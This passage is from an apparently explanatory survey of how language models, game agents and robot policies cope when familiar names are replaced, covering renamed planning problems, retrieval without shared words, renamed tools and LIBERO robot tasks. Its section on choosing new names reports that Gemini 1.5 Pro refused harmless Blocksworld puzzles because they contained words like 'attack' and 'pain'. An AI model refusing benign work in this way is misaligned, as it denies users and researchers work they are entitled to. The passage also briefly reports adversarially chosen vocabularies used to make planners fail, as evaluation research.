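where $r$ is the immediate reward, $o'$ is the next observation and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening the trapdoor under the rug earns 10 points, that nothing after it earns any, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The value of opening the trapdoor, code 0x16bb, approaches 10. Moving the rug, code 0x3a04, earns nothing by itself but leads to the trapdoor, so its value approaches 9. The agent ends up moving the rug and opening the trapdoor without any information about rugs or trapdoors.

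Two other features make the table easier to learn. The games are mostly deterministic, so a command usually has the same result each time. The agent also chooses from a short list of commands that work in the current situation instead of composing its own.

To check whether predictability explained the result, Yao and colleagues changed the random seed in every round, so the thief in Zork I, for example, turned up at different times. The text agent still had no advantage over the hashed agent, with both averaging about 17% of the maximum score in one run per game.

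None of these agents played well, though. Their scores come mainly from the early parts of long games, where there is little to memorise. The experiment shows that agents can reach this level without using the meaning of words, but they might need it to get much further.

### From Zork I to Zork III

To test whether anything the agents learned in Zork I would help in a related game, the researchers froze the part of each agent that turns text into vectors and trained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps.

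The hashed agent scored about 0.3 out of 7. It gives every new text a new random vector, so this is the score of an agent that carries over nothing it learned before. The ordinary text agent did even worse, probably because its vectors had become so specialized for predicting rewards in Zork I that they hindered it in Zork III.

While training on Zork I, a third agent also had to read two successive descriptions, infer the command that came between them, and write it out. It scored about 1 on Zork III, while agents trained from scratch on Zork III for ten times as long scored about 0.4.

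This is modest evidence that an agent can learn something reusable from game text. A score of 1 out of 7 is low, and the two games were the most similar in the collection. The agent also had no pretrained knowledge of English, so it presumably benefited from words and commands that both games use, which could partly be word matching from one game to the next. But a test on a new game can reveal an advantage from reading that repeated play in one game hides.

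### Blocksworld with the wrong words

Planning problems avoid this kind of memorising by giving the agent a new problem each time, along with a full statement of the rules. In Blocksworld, a hand builds a particular stack by moving one block at a time, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of planning tests for language models. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems, as well as versions that replace the original names with misleading words or random strings. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), Drew McDermott had already introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of particular puzzles.

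The version with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up x from the table | attack x |
| put x down on the table | succumb x |
| take x off y | feast x from y |
| put x on y | overcome x from y |
| nothing is on top of x | province x |
| x is on the table | planet x |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding x | pain x |
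| x is on y | x craves y |

The model sees only the names in the right-hand column. In a small problem, b craves c and the goal is for c to crave b. (In other words, the agent has to swap the order of two stacked blocks.) This is the solution, step by step:

| Action | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | b craves c, province b, planet c, harmony |
| Feast b from c | b craves c, province b, harmony | pain b, province c, planet c |
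| Succumb b | pain b | province b, planet b, province c, planet c, harmony |
| Attack c | province c, planet c, harmony | pain c, province b, planet b |
| Overcome c from b | pain c, province b | c craves b, province c, planet b, harmony |

A solver can find this plan by matching strings, without knowing that "craves" means "is on top of". The goal contains "craves", and the only action that produces "craves" is "overcome". "Overcome c from b" requires "pain c" and "province b". "Attack c" produces "pain c" but requires "province c", which is missing at the start. "Feast b from c" produces "province c" but removes "harmony", and "succumb b" restores "harmony".

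So word matching works as well here as it does with the original names. It isn't really cheating, because the rules define each word only by where it appears in them. Conventional planning programs treat all names as arbitrary symbols, so renaming makes no difference to them. One such program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

Besides matching words, the solver has to keep track of which facts each action makes false, and choose between actions that produce the same fact. GPT-4 failed at this in a problem where a craves b, d craves c, and the goal is for c to crave a. Its plan used only valid names but broke the rules. It correctly began by feasting a from b and succumbing a. Then it attacked d, which requires "planet d", even though d still craved c. Its last step was to feast c from a, which is possible only if c already craves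 a.

### From GPT-4 to o1

With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems with the original names, 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. Without the example, it solved 210 with the original names, 1 with misleading names and none with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any planning ability it had probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

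"Pattern matching" here means reusing patterns from the training text, such as the usual order of picking up and stacking, rather than matching strings within the prompt. An agent that was good at matching strings would have kept more of its score, because all the strings still matched.

GPT-4 still did worse in the misleading version of Blocksworld when it was combined with other programs. When a plan checker pointed out its errors and let it try again up to 15 times, GPT-4 corrected 41 of 50 failed plans in ordinary Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 in the misleading version. The researchers also gave GPT-4's plans to a planning program as a starting point. In ordinary Blocksworld, this cut the program's average search from 15.8 steps to 8.9. In the misleading version, the program needed 16.1 steps, slightly more than if it had started with an empty plan.

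Of 50 people who tried an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 39 solved it. The study didn't test people on the renamed version, so it doesn't show how much they would also rely on familiar names.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) added a full translation of the new words to the prompt, explaining, for example, that "harmony" means an empty hand. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. Even with the meanings, it apparently couldn't translate the problem, plan in the familiar terms and translate the answer back.

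OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model to do well. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview, no example | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The drop for o1-preview is large, but it started from a much higher score. It also took longer on renamed problems, averaging 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 with random strings, compared with 40 for the originals. With random strings it wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible, an error it never made with the original names. The two renamed scores aren't quite comparable, because Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format when they switched to random strings.

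Training a model on planning problems doesn't seem to be a general remedy. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained models on 4,000 problems from each of several planning domains, but the models did poorly on problems unlike those in training.

### Frontier models on harder problems

The later results are much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 45 new problems from each of eight planning domains, including elevator control, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The problems are far larger than those in PlanBench, which has at most five blocks in its Blocksworld problems. The new ones have up to 477. In the renamed version, random strings replace the names of all actions, conditions and objects. These are the numbers solved out of 360, including results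 for the models added in the 2026 version of the paper:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best conventional program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 problems with either the original or the replaced names, given half an hour per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many with the names replaced. The claim that language models can't plan without familiar names is now out of date, though it was fair in 2023.

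The models still do better with familiar names, but the size of the loss is uncertain because each model had one attempt per problem. Some scores went up after the renaming, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on delivery problems, where it solved 30 with the original names and 34 with random strings. A difference of a few problems in one domain is therefore weak evidence, and some of the 14-problem drop in Gemini's total could also be chance.

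Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This increase was clearer than the drop in its score. Familiar names may therefore reduce the amount of reasoning a model needs, even when it can solve the problems without them. A test that limited the length of the reasoning would probably show a larger drop in score.

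### Recognizing the puzzle from its structure

A model can sometimes recognize a puzzle even when random strings replace every name. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognized four of the eight domains from the structure of their rules: Blocksworld, Sokoban, the deliveries and a floor-painting puzzle. A model that recognizes Sokoban can put the usual names back and use what it has learned about the game.

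With the names replaced, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognized (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the other four (134, down from 141). If recognition were the main reason for its success, it should have lost more in the other four. The comparison is rough, because the groups differ in difficulty and a model may recognize a puzzle without writing this down, but it suggests that Gemini can solve renamed problems without first identifying them.

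Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, saw a clearer case of recognition in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The model recognized the puzzle most easily when the names were random strings, even though these seem to remove the most meaning. It explicitly identified the problem as Blocksworld, translated the strings back, and used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for versions with misleading words. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included some renamed version of the puzzle.

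### The choice of new names

An October 2026 study separates the effect of names from the difficulty of the problem. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names of actions and conditions with meaningless strings. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same throughout. The model Qwen 2.5-72B had these success rates:

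| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The last two rows differ by only one of the 40 problems. The overall fall, from 27 problems to 16, is more convincing. The researchers also found that a simple calculation, which ignores everything that actions make false, predicts the length of the shortest solution well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains. Its result doesn't depend on the names, so it can't predict which problems a model will fail because of them.

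Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easy the vocabulary is to interpret, but miscopied names may account for part of it. The model never refused to answer, and its additional errors were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow. A plan also counted as wrong if it contained a name that wasn't in the renamed rules, so a model that could solve the problem would still fail if it miscopied a meaningless string.

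Some new names also lower the score much more than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the same 300 problems with 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with the original names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones. It did worst when the new names together described some other activity, such as planting and harvesting or the stages of a court case, and better when they were largely unrelated words.

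The likely reason is that misleading words both remove the right meaning and supply a wrong one. "Plant" and "harvest" suggest an order of events that may conflict with the rules, and the model has to keep overriding it. Words can also interfere by triggering a refusal. Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't test Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses words like "attack" and "pain", because the model refused to answer on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

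Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a model to choose new names that make other models fail. The rules stayed the same, yet success rates fell by over 70% in some cases, far more than with random names. So a good score on one set of new names doesn't show that a model can handle every set. At a minimum, a test should try several sets and report the range of scores.

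### Nonsense words that suggest a story

Nonsense words can still mislead a model even though they have no meaning, as Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) found in *Lomekwi*. Their game is about inventing tools. The player is in a vault with about ten locked doors and has a limited number of actions. Examining a door produces a random key and a shard. The player can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can discover which two kinds of shard combine into a machine that produces the missing keys.

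A model that has read about crafting games could guess some of this from words such as "shard" and "machine". The researchers therefore gave the doors, keys, shards and machine new names in every game, so that a model couldn't learn the names from earlier games either. They compared three kinds of names by having Claude Opus play 40 games with each:

| Kind of name | Example | Games won | Typical problem |
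|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense | mifkand | 24 of 40 | invented rules and objects |
| Random letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | lost track of its objects |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | none reported |

Given the nonsense words, the model made up a fantasy game. In one case it produced a hint that the game had never given, about fusing three things into a "masterglyph". It then invented a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault and wrote its own victory messages. The researchers think the model made up a story because the words read like names from a fantasy world.

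The transcripts show that the model had misunderstood the game, but the scores alone would not have revealed it. Winning 24 games is hardly different from winning 26, and the model often won despite its false beliefs by searching for keys one at a time. Some of the words also still had a trace of meaning. For example, "varmkey" ends in "key". The researchers' filter checked for real four-letter words at the start or end of a name, so it could miss a three-letter one.

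Random strings didn't suggest a story, but the model misremembered what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. It scored zero, which is surprising given that o1-preview scored 37% on planning problems with strings twice as long. One difference is that a planning model receives the whole problem at once and can reason about it at length, whereas in *Lomekwi* the model had to reproduce the strings correctly over dozens of short turns.

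Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conclude that a new name should suggest nothing and be simple enough to copy reliably. They used single letters for the rest of their experiments. The same advice applies to planning tests. If single letters in Blocksworld lowered performance much less than random strings, much of the drop attributed to missing meaning would be due to strings that are hard to copy.

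The comparison has no version with ordinary names, so it can't show how much familiar words would have helped. The renaming was also partial, because verbs such as "combine" and "examine" kept their usual meanings.

### What consistent renaming leaves intact

The tests differ in how much they take away:

| Test | What changes | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed adventure games | each whole text becomes a fixed code | recognizing a text it has seen before |
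| Mystery Blocksworld | actions and conditions get misleading names | matching strings, the structure of the rules |
| Corrêa and colleagues | actions, conditions and objects get random names | matching strings, the structure of the rules |
| *Lomekwi* | objects get new names in each game | matching strings, the ordinary verbs |

Only the hashed games prevent word matching, and in those the agent managed by using memory. In the other tests, any name in the rules is spelled the same way in the problem and in the agent's answer.

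A model that solves a renamed problem may be doing more than matching strings. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked at the vectors inside QwQ-32B while it worked. In one set of names, "attack" meant "pick up", and its vector gradually became more like the vectors for the words that meant "pick up" in the other sets. When the researchers inserted these later vectors early in the model's reasoning, its success rate rose from about a third to as much as 43%. The model was evidently working out what the new word meant from its role in the rules, and this helped it plan.

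But the shared strings made this learning possible. The model could collect everything in the rules about "attack" because the action was always called "attack". None of these scores measures whether the model can work out that two different words refer to the same action.

Conventional planning programs work just as well when every name is replaced consistently, but they cannot link different words for the same thing because they match only identical strings. If the goal were for c to be "on" b but the rules used only "craves", a program like Scorpion Maidu would find no action that produces the goal. *EvoPlan* (2026) includes a Blocksworld test with renamed rules and a goal in plain words. Its planner has to rewrite the goal in the rules' vocabulary before it can search for a plan.

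## Language models searching documents and tool lists without shared words

A language model knows many words for the same thing, so unlike a conventional planning program, it can connect a goal with a rule that uses different vocabulary. Agents built on these models rely on this ability to find the relevant line in a long manual or choose a tool (a program they can call) from a list. In tests of both tasks, models make more mistakes when the words differ. The difference in wording explains only part of this increase, because the tests also require models to recall facts or do without names they know from training.

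### Yuki and the Semper Opera House

To test how well a model searches a long text, researchers usually hide one sentence, the "needle", in a "haystack" of irrelevant text and ask the model about it. The question normally repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching strings. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removes most of this overlap. In one example, the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

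In one needle, Yuki lives next to an opera house, and the question is who has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden and someone who lives next to it has presumably been to the city. But the needle doesn't mention Dresden, and the question doesn't mention an opera house. This is called a one-hop question. In the harder, two-hop version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model must also know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles rely on common sense, such as one in which Yuki is vegan and the question is who can't eat fish-based meals.

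Modarressi and colleagues measured overlap as the share of the question's words that also occur in the needle. It was 0.07 in NoLiMa and 0.91 in the original needle test.

The researchers built the benchmark's haystacks from short pieces of ten books. They removed sentences with words too similar to the question's keywords and used Llama 3.3 70B to look for passages that might suggest a wrong answer. One of the researchers then checked those passages by hand. The benchmark has 58 question-needle pairs. Each needle is tested at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which makes 7,540 tests at each text length.

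These are some of the scores for the 12 models in the study. The base score is the average of a model's best results on texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens:

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 59.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 75.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% | 48.2% |
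| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.6% | 14.2% |

At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models scored less than half their base score, although their makers claimed support for at least 128,000 tokens. These models are now old, and later ones do much better.

### A missing word or a missing fact

A model can fail the Dresden question because no shared word leads it to the needle, or because it doesn't know where the opera house is. NoLiMa's variations change these two things in different combinations:

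| Question | Word shared with the needle | Fact the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who has been to Dresden? | none | the opera house is in Dresden |
| Who has been to Saxony? | none | the same, and Dresden is in Saxony |
| Who lives next to the Semper Opera House? | the name of the building | none |
| Who has been to Dresden? (with a list of names to choose from) | "Yuki" | the opera house is in Dresden |

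The most obvious control is to ask directly about the building, and models answer that question accurately even in long texts. But the direct question both restores the shared words and removes the need for the fact, so it can't show whether the problem was the lack of shared words or the need for the fact.

The multiple-choice version better separates finding the needle from connecting Dresden with the opera house. The model still has to make that connection, but it can find the needle by looking for "Yuki". This makes the task much easier, so much of the difficulty must lie in finding the sentence. The wrong names should also occur in the text, because otherwise a model could choose the only name it finds without thinking about Dresden.

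The base score also helps check whether a model knows the facts it needs. GPT-4o answered almost every question in short texts, so its 30-point drop at 32,000 tokens can't be due to ignorance of German landmarks. This is less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, which missed nearly a quarter of the questions even in short texts.

### How a long text drowns out a weak link

Modarressi and colleagues blame the attention mechanism, which has more trouble picking out the relevant sentence as the text grows if there is no literal match. The softmax calculation from the beginning shows how this could happen. Suppose the needle scores $s$ and every other token scores 0. In a text of $n$ tokens, the needle's share of the attention is

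$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

Let $s$ be 10 for a shared word and 6 for a word that is only related in meaning (both values are invented):

| Length of text | Shared word | Related word |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 99% | 62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 29% |
| 32,000 tokens | 41% | 1% |

The weaker link is good enough in a short text but almost disappears in a long one. These percentages don't predict accuracy, because real models have many attention heads in many layers, but they show why length could hurt performance much more when the words differ.

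Several results fit this explanation. On harder questions, the length of the text affected accuracy more than the needle's position in it. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a similar effect for whole passages. Passages that a search retrieved for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, even though the passage with the answer was always included.

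Changing how a model represents word positions can help too. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), one such change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The change presumably didn't add to the model's knowledge of geography, so some of its earlier mistakes must have come from failing to find or use the needle. But this is far from a complete remedy, since Qwen3-4B rose only from 4.0% to 8.3% at 32,000 tokens.

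*Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) labels passages with categories such as buildings and landmarks, and defines the categories in the prompt. At 32,000 tokens, this raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 45.6% to 52.4%. The definitions alone raised it to 49.9%. The labels give the prompt and the text some words in common, which may be why adding them helped a little more. However, Pal and colleagues based the categories on NoLiMa's own keywords, a hint that a real agent wouldn't have.

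### Results from newer models

The most informative recent results come from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They used two of NoLiMa's five groups of needles, about characters who are vegan or lactose intolerant. A one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and a two-hop question asks who can't eat Brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The longest texts had a million characters, or very roughly 250,000 tokens. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 16 when the model gave only an answer:

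| Model | One-hop, 100,000 characters | Two-hop, 100,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 4 | too long | too long |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14 | too long | too long |

GPT-5's results show that a model can search a text far longer than 32,000 tokens and find a needle that shares no words with the question. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and this part of the study didn't test its successors. The weaker models still lose accuracy, especially when they have to supply an additional fact.

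The absolute scores are probably too high, because this selection of needles seems easier than the full set. GPT-4o got 30 of 32 questions right (94%) at about 25,000 tokens, but in the original study it scored 81.6% at 16,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000. Each cell also has only 16 questions, so differences between cells may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash got nine two-hop questions right at 20,000 characters and 15 at 50,000, which is very weak evidence that longer texts help.

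Later work also reuses the same small set of questions. *HeadMem* (2026), for example, puts the 58 pairs into texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The pairs have been public since early 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

Models handle the extra fact better when they write out some reasoning. When Banerjee and colleagues let models write up to three sentences before answering, instead of just giving an answer with line numbers, accuracy rose by an average of 27 points on two-hop questions and 9 on one-hop questions. The gain on two-hop questions was 12 points when the models had to give line numbers in both cases, so part of the 27-point gain came from dropping that requirement. One possible reason for the rest is that a model that writes "Brandade contains fish, so a vegan can't eat it" can then match its own word "vegan" with the needle.

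Banerjee and colleagues also added the missing fact to the text, in a sentence that describes Brandade as a fish dish. That sentence also contains the question's keyword, so it restores some word matching and doesn't test for missing knowledge alone.

In another version, the added sentence was false, such as one saying that falafel contains minced lamb. The correct answer was then that the vegan can't eat falafel. Average accuracy was 69%, compared with 76% when the added sentence was true. So the models usually followed the text even when it was false, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 16 points.

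### Searching before reading

Many agents read only the passages of a manual that a separate search program selects. The program turns each passage and the question into vectors, and passes on only the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. If the right passage isn't among them, the language model can't make up for the omission.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how many lines such a search had to return to include the evidence in every test. In texts of 10,000 characters, with 66 lines on average, it needed two lines for one-hop questions and ten for two-hop questions. In texts of a million characters, with 5,730 lines on average, it needed 96 and 890 lines, respectively. These are worst cases, and most of the evidence would turn up sooner. But an agent that reads only the top ten results could easily miss a sentence about a vegan when it searches for "Brandade", even if its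 language model could make the connection.

### Tools under new names

Agents usually choose tools from a short list, so length matters less. Each tool has a name, a description, and arguments, the labeled values that the agent must fill in. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed these parts separately in about 1,000 requests from two existing benchmarks. The correct tool was always available, and no list had more than ten tools.

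In one example, the user wants the conversion rate from euros to dollars on a certain date, and the correct tool is `currency_conversion.get_rate`. The researchers made these changes:

- **Tool renamed.** The tool becomes `fx_historical_lookup`, with the same description.
- **Description rewritten.** "Currency conversion rate" becomes a "foreign exchange mid-market reference rate", but the tool keeps its name.
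- **Arguments renamed.** `from_currency` becomes `source_unit`, and `date` becomes `temporal_ref`.
- **All three.** The name, description and arguments all change.
- **Distractors added.** The original tool stays as it was, but the list gains tools with similar names, such as `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast`.

These are the error rates. Most columns count only wrong or nonexistent tools, but the two marked with an asterisk also count mistakes in the arguments:

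| Model | Original | Description rewritten | Distractors added | Tool renamed | Arguments renamed* | All three* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 19.4% | 29.3% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 39.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 10.1% | 17.8% | 26.7% | 22.6% | 34.3% |
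| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 25.6% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 28.4% |

Even GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent model, made five times as many errors when the correct tool had a new name. However, the four stronger models ran with reasoning turned off, and they might do considerably better with it on, since a few sentences of reasoning helped so much with Brandade.

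Renaming the arguments hardly affected which tool Llama 3.1 8B chose. Excluding argument mistakes, it chose the wrong tool in about 26% of cases, up from 23% with the original names. When it chose the right tool, it made argument mistakes in 27% of cases, up from 12%.

### Which changes remove overlap with the request

The currency request contains "conversion" and "rate", and so do the tool's original name and description. Renaming the tool `fx_historical_lookup` removes the overlap from the name, but a model could still find the tool by matching words in the description. Rewriting the description instead removes most of the overlap there but leaves it in the name. Only the version with all three changes removes nearly all the overlap, though "rate" remains in the description.

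Renaming a tool's arguments removes familiar names, and for some requests it also removes word overlap. The currency request gives a date but doesn't contain the word "date", so changing `date` to `temporal_ref` removes only the familiar name. In another request, the user asks the agent to send an email and uses the words "recipient", "subject" and "message". These are the tool's original argument names, so changing them to `target_addr`, `msg_title` and `content_payload` removes both the familiar names and the overlap.

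Some of the rewritten descriptions also require knowing a fact about the world, as the Dresden question does. For a request to translate a sentence into Amharic, for example, the new description mentions only a language in Ge'ez script. A model that chose the wrong tool might not have known that Amharic uses this script.

The distractors make shared words a less reliable guide. If a user wants to book a flight, `book_flight` still matches the request, but `book_flight_insurance` now contains the same two words. An irrelevant sentence about Dresden has a similar effect in NoLiMa. The lists also become longer, and a list that had one email tool and one recipe tool now has three email tools, so models would probably make some additional errors even if they ignored shared words.

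### Names the models expect

Renaming a tool caused more wrong choices than rewriting its description, even though the unchanged description explained what the tool does. A model might depend on words shared by the name and the request, or it might be used to the old name.

One typical mistake in the study was calling a tool by its old name, which was no longer in the list. Models sometimes called `send_email` after it was renamed `msg_dispatch`, even though the only other tool in the original list was for finding recipes, so they could have chosen correctly by elimination. They can't get the old name by matching the request against the list, so they must remember it or make it up from the user's words.

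To measure these expectations, Qi and colleagues removed the tool lists and asked six models for a tool call ten times per request. On average, a model's most common name for a request appeared in 61% to 78% of its answers. The researchers then compared lists that used this name with lists that used a different one. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in about 5% of cases when the list used its most common name, however strong its preference for that name was. When the list used a different name, its error rate rose from 18% where the preference was weakest to 79% where it was strongest.

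This is good evidence that expectations from training matter, and they work much like memorised roles. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of word overlap. A model probably strongly prefers `send_email` partly because the user has just asked it to "send an email". In such cases, renaming the tool also removes more of the overlap.

Qi and colleagues' control for unfamiliar names has a similar problem. If a model prefers `fetch_weather_info`, the control renames the tool to `retrieve_weather_data`, which is new but keeps the word "weather". A classifier trained on the model's internal states detected much less conflict with this kind of name than with `geo_obs_historical`, so novelty alone isn't the cause. But `retrieve_weather_data` keeps both the meaning and a useful word, so the control can't show which of them reduces the conflict.

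Their remedy, EscapeGuard, provides better evidence that the models can work without shared words. When the classifier detects a conflict, EscapeGuard strengthens the model's attention to the names and descriptions in the list. This cut Llama 3.1 8B's errors on renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6%. In the version with all three changes, total errors fell from 59.6% to 25.4%, and most of the remaining ones seem to be in the arguments. Judging by the published averages, the model chose the wrong tool in only about 7% of cases when the arguments or all three parts had changed. So it could often connect the request with a tool that shared almost none of its words, as long as its attention to the list was strong enough.

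Five earlier methods for reducing tool errors trained models on familiar names. All five helped with the original names but increased errors on renamed tools by 2 to 9 points. Training on altered names reduced Llama's errors on renamed tools to 35.3% but increased its errors with rewritten descriptions and distractors.

### Words on both sides

In both tasks, the model has to link words to other words. It can connect Dresden with the Semper Opera House because both names occur in its training text, often together. This is closer to recognizing a held-out synonym than to learning that the arbitrary code 4 stands for the dog in Messenger.

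The results still matter for an agent that perceives its world, because it may have to find the right sentence in a long manual after it has recognized an object. Messenger hardly tests this, since its manuals have at most six descriptions. But a model could find every needle in NoLiMa and still be unable to tell which object in a camera image its instructions mention.

Tools are a little more like entities, because an agent can learn what they do by using them. It could call `msg_dispatch`, see that this sent an email, and remember the name for next time. Qi and colleagues scored single calls without running the tools, so their agents could not learn this way.

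## Robots given a different word for the same object

A robot that sees through cameras can't match the word "stove" in an instruction to text in its surroundings, because it sees the stove only as pixels. Shared words can still help the robot when a new instruction repeats words from the instructions it trained on. A robot trained with the word "stove" may fail when someone says "hob", as Hill and colleagues' agent often failed when "cushion" replaced "pillow".

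The success rate alone can't show whether a robot depends on familiar words. The robot may succeed with a new word by ignoring the instruction and doing what it always does in that scene, or it may reach for the right object but fail because it mishandles it.

### Robot policies and the LIBERO tasks

A vision-language-action policy is a robot controller that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, add a part that generates actions, and train the result on demonstrations. Examples are OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

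Most tests of how these policies use language rely on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each, and each task has 50 fixed starting states, according to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026):

- Spatial: put a black bowl on a plate. The instruction tells the robot which bowl to take by its location.
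- Object: put a grocery item, such as the alphabet soup, in a basket.
- Goal: perform one of ten different tasks that all start from the same scene.
- Long: complete a task with several steps.

The standard test repeats the training instructions word for word, so a high score shows nothing about other wordings. The suites also differ in how much a policy needs the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates when a generic command such as "do something" replaces every instruction:

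| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29.2% | 43.4% | 2.2% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 47.8% | 56.2% | 10.8% | 72.8% |

A policy that always performed the same Goal task would score 10%, so neither policy could work out the task there. In the other suites, a policy can often infer the task from the scene alone.

### High scores from policies that ignore the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording. A language model rewrote the instructions, sometimes heavily. In one example, "the plate" became "the flat surface used for holding food". The ten policies tested lost an average of 25.3 points on the rewritten instructions, the second-smallest loss among the seven kinds of change.

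The researchers considered three explanations for this apparent robustness. The policies might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because replacing keywords made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT, the policy that had prompted the question.

They then gave the policies blank instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. In another test, called goal replacement, they named a different object in the same scene and changed the goal to match. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the cases they looked at, the policy carried out its original task. For example, when the instruction asked for the butter, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup.

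So the good scores on rewritten instructions were misleading, at least in the Object suite. But the average across suites hides a large difference. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, list OpenVLA-OFT's results separately:

| Suite | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 80.5% |
| Object | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 53.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 87.0% |

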